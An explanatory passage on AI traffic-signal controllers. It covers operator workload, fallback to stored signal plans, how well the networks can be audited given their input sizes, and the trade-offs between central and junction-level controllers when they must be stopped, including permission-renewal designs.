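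Human operators can handle events that no plan covers, such as a crash that blocks half a junction, but they can't replace a whole system quickly. Before the Chaoyang system, police watched the worst spots at rush hour and changed signals by hand when necessary. The software now checks all 62 of its junctions every 15 to 20 minutes. An operator who needed three minutes for each would take more than three hours to check them all. When the system fails, signals must therefore switch to stored plans immediately and automatically, before people are sent to the few junctions where those plans work badly. Beijing News welcomes the time that the system frees for other police work, but operators who rarely adjust signals may lose practice.

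Ding and Pournaras suggest that when learning or communication becomes unreliable, an agent that learns while controlling real traffic could make smaller changes to its policy, rely more on its own trusted data, or behave conservatively until coordination returns.

### Checking the controller and stopping it

The size of a controller's input affects how easily it can be audited more than the number of controllers does, although a single controller has the advantage of one set of weights and one log. The speed-limit network on Interstate 24 has five inputs. With speeds rounded to 1 mph (from 0 to 80), occupancies rounded to 1% and five possible limits downstream, there are 81² × 101² × 5, or about 335 million, possible combinations. At a million combinations per second, an engineer could check the network's answer to all of them in under six minutes, and the result would hold for all 67 gantries.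 The Shenzhen group's central agent reads 80 queues, each from 0 to 50, which gives more than 10¹³⁶ combinations, so an auditor can only test a sample.

Copies lose this advantage if they have a memory, as HALight's signals do, because the same reading can then lead to different actions. HALight also has a separate network for every signal, so its 16 signals need 16 audits. Even a complete check of one copy doesn't show how a group of copies will behave, for example when they all respond to the same error.

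A single central controller is the easiest to stop, because one switch at the traffic centre can return every signal to its stored plan. If controllers run in the cabinets at each junction, an engineer may have to visit every cabinet to stop them. However, an engineer can switch off one faulty local controller and leave the rest running, while stopping a faulty central controller removes its benefit from every junction.

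Remote control of the cabinets would let the centre stop local controllers too, but only while the links work. Designers must therefore decide what a signal should do when it loses contact with the centre. If it keeps running its learned policy, it keeps working through a network failure, but the centre cannot stop the policy until the link returns. If it returns to a stored plan unless the centre regularly renews the policy's permission to run, the centre can always stop the policy by withholding renewal, but every network failure stops it too. The second choice gives a decentralised system the same single point of failure as a central one, although the signals revert to fixed timing instead of going dark.
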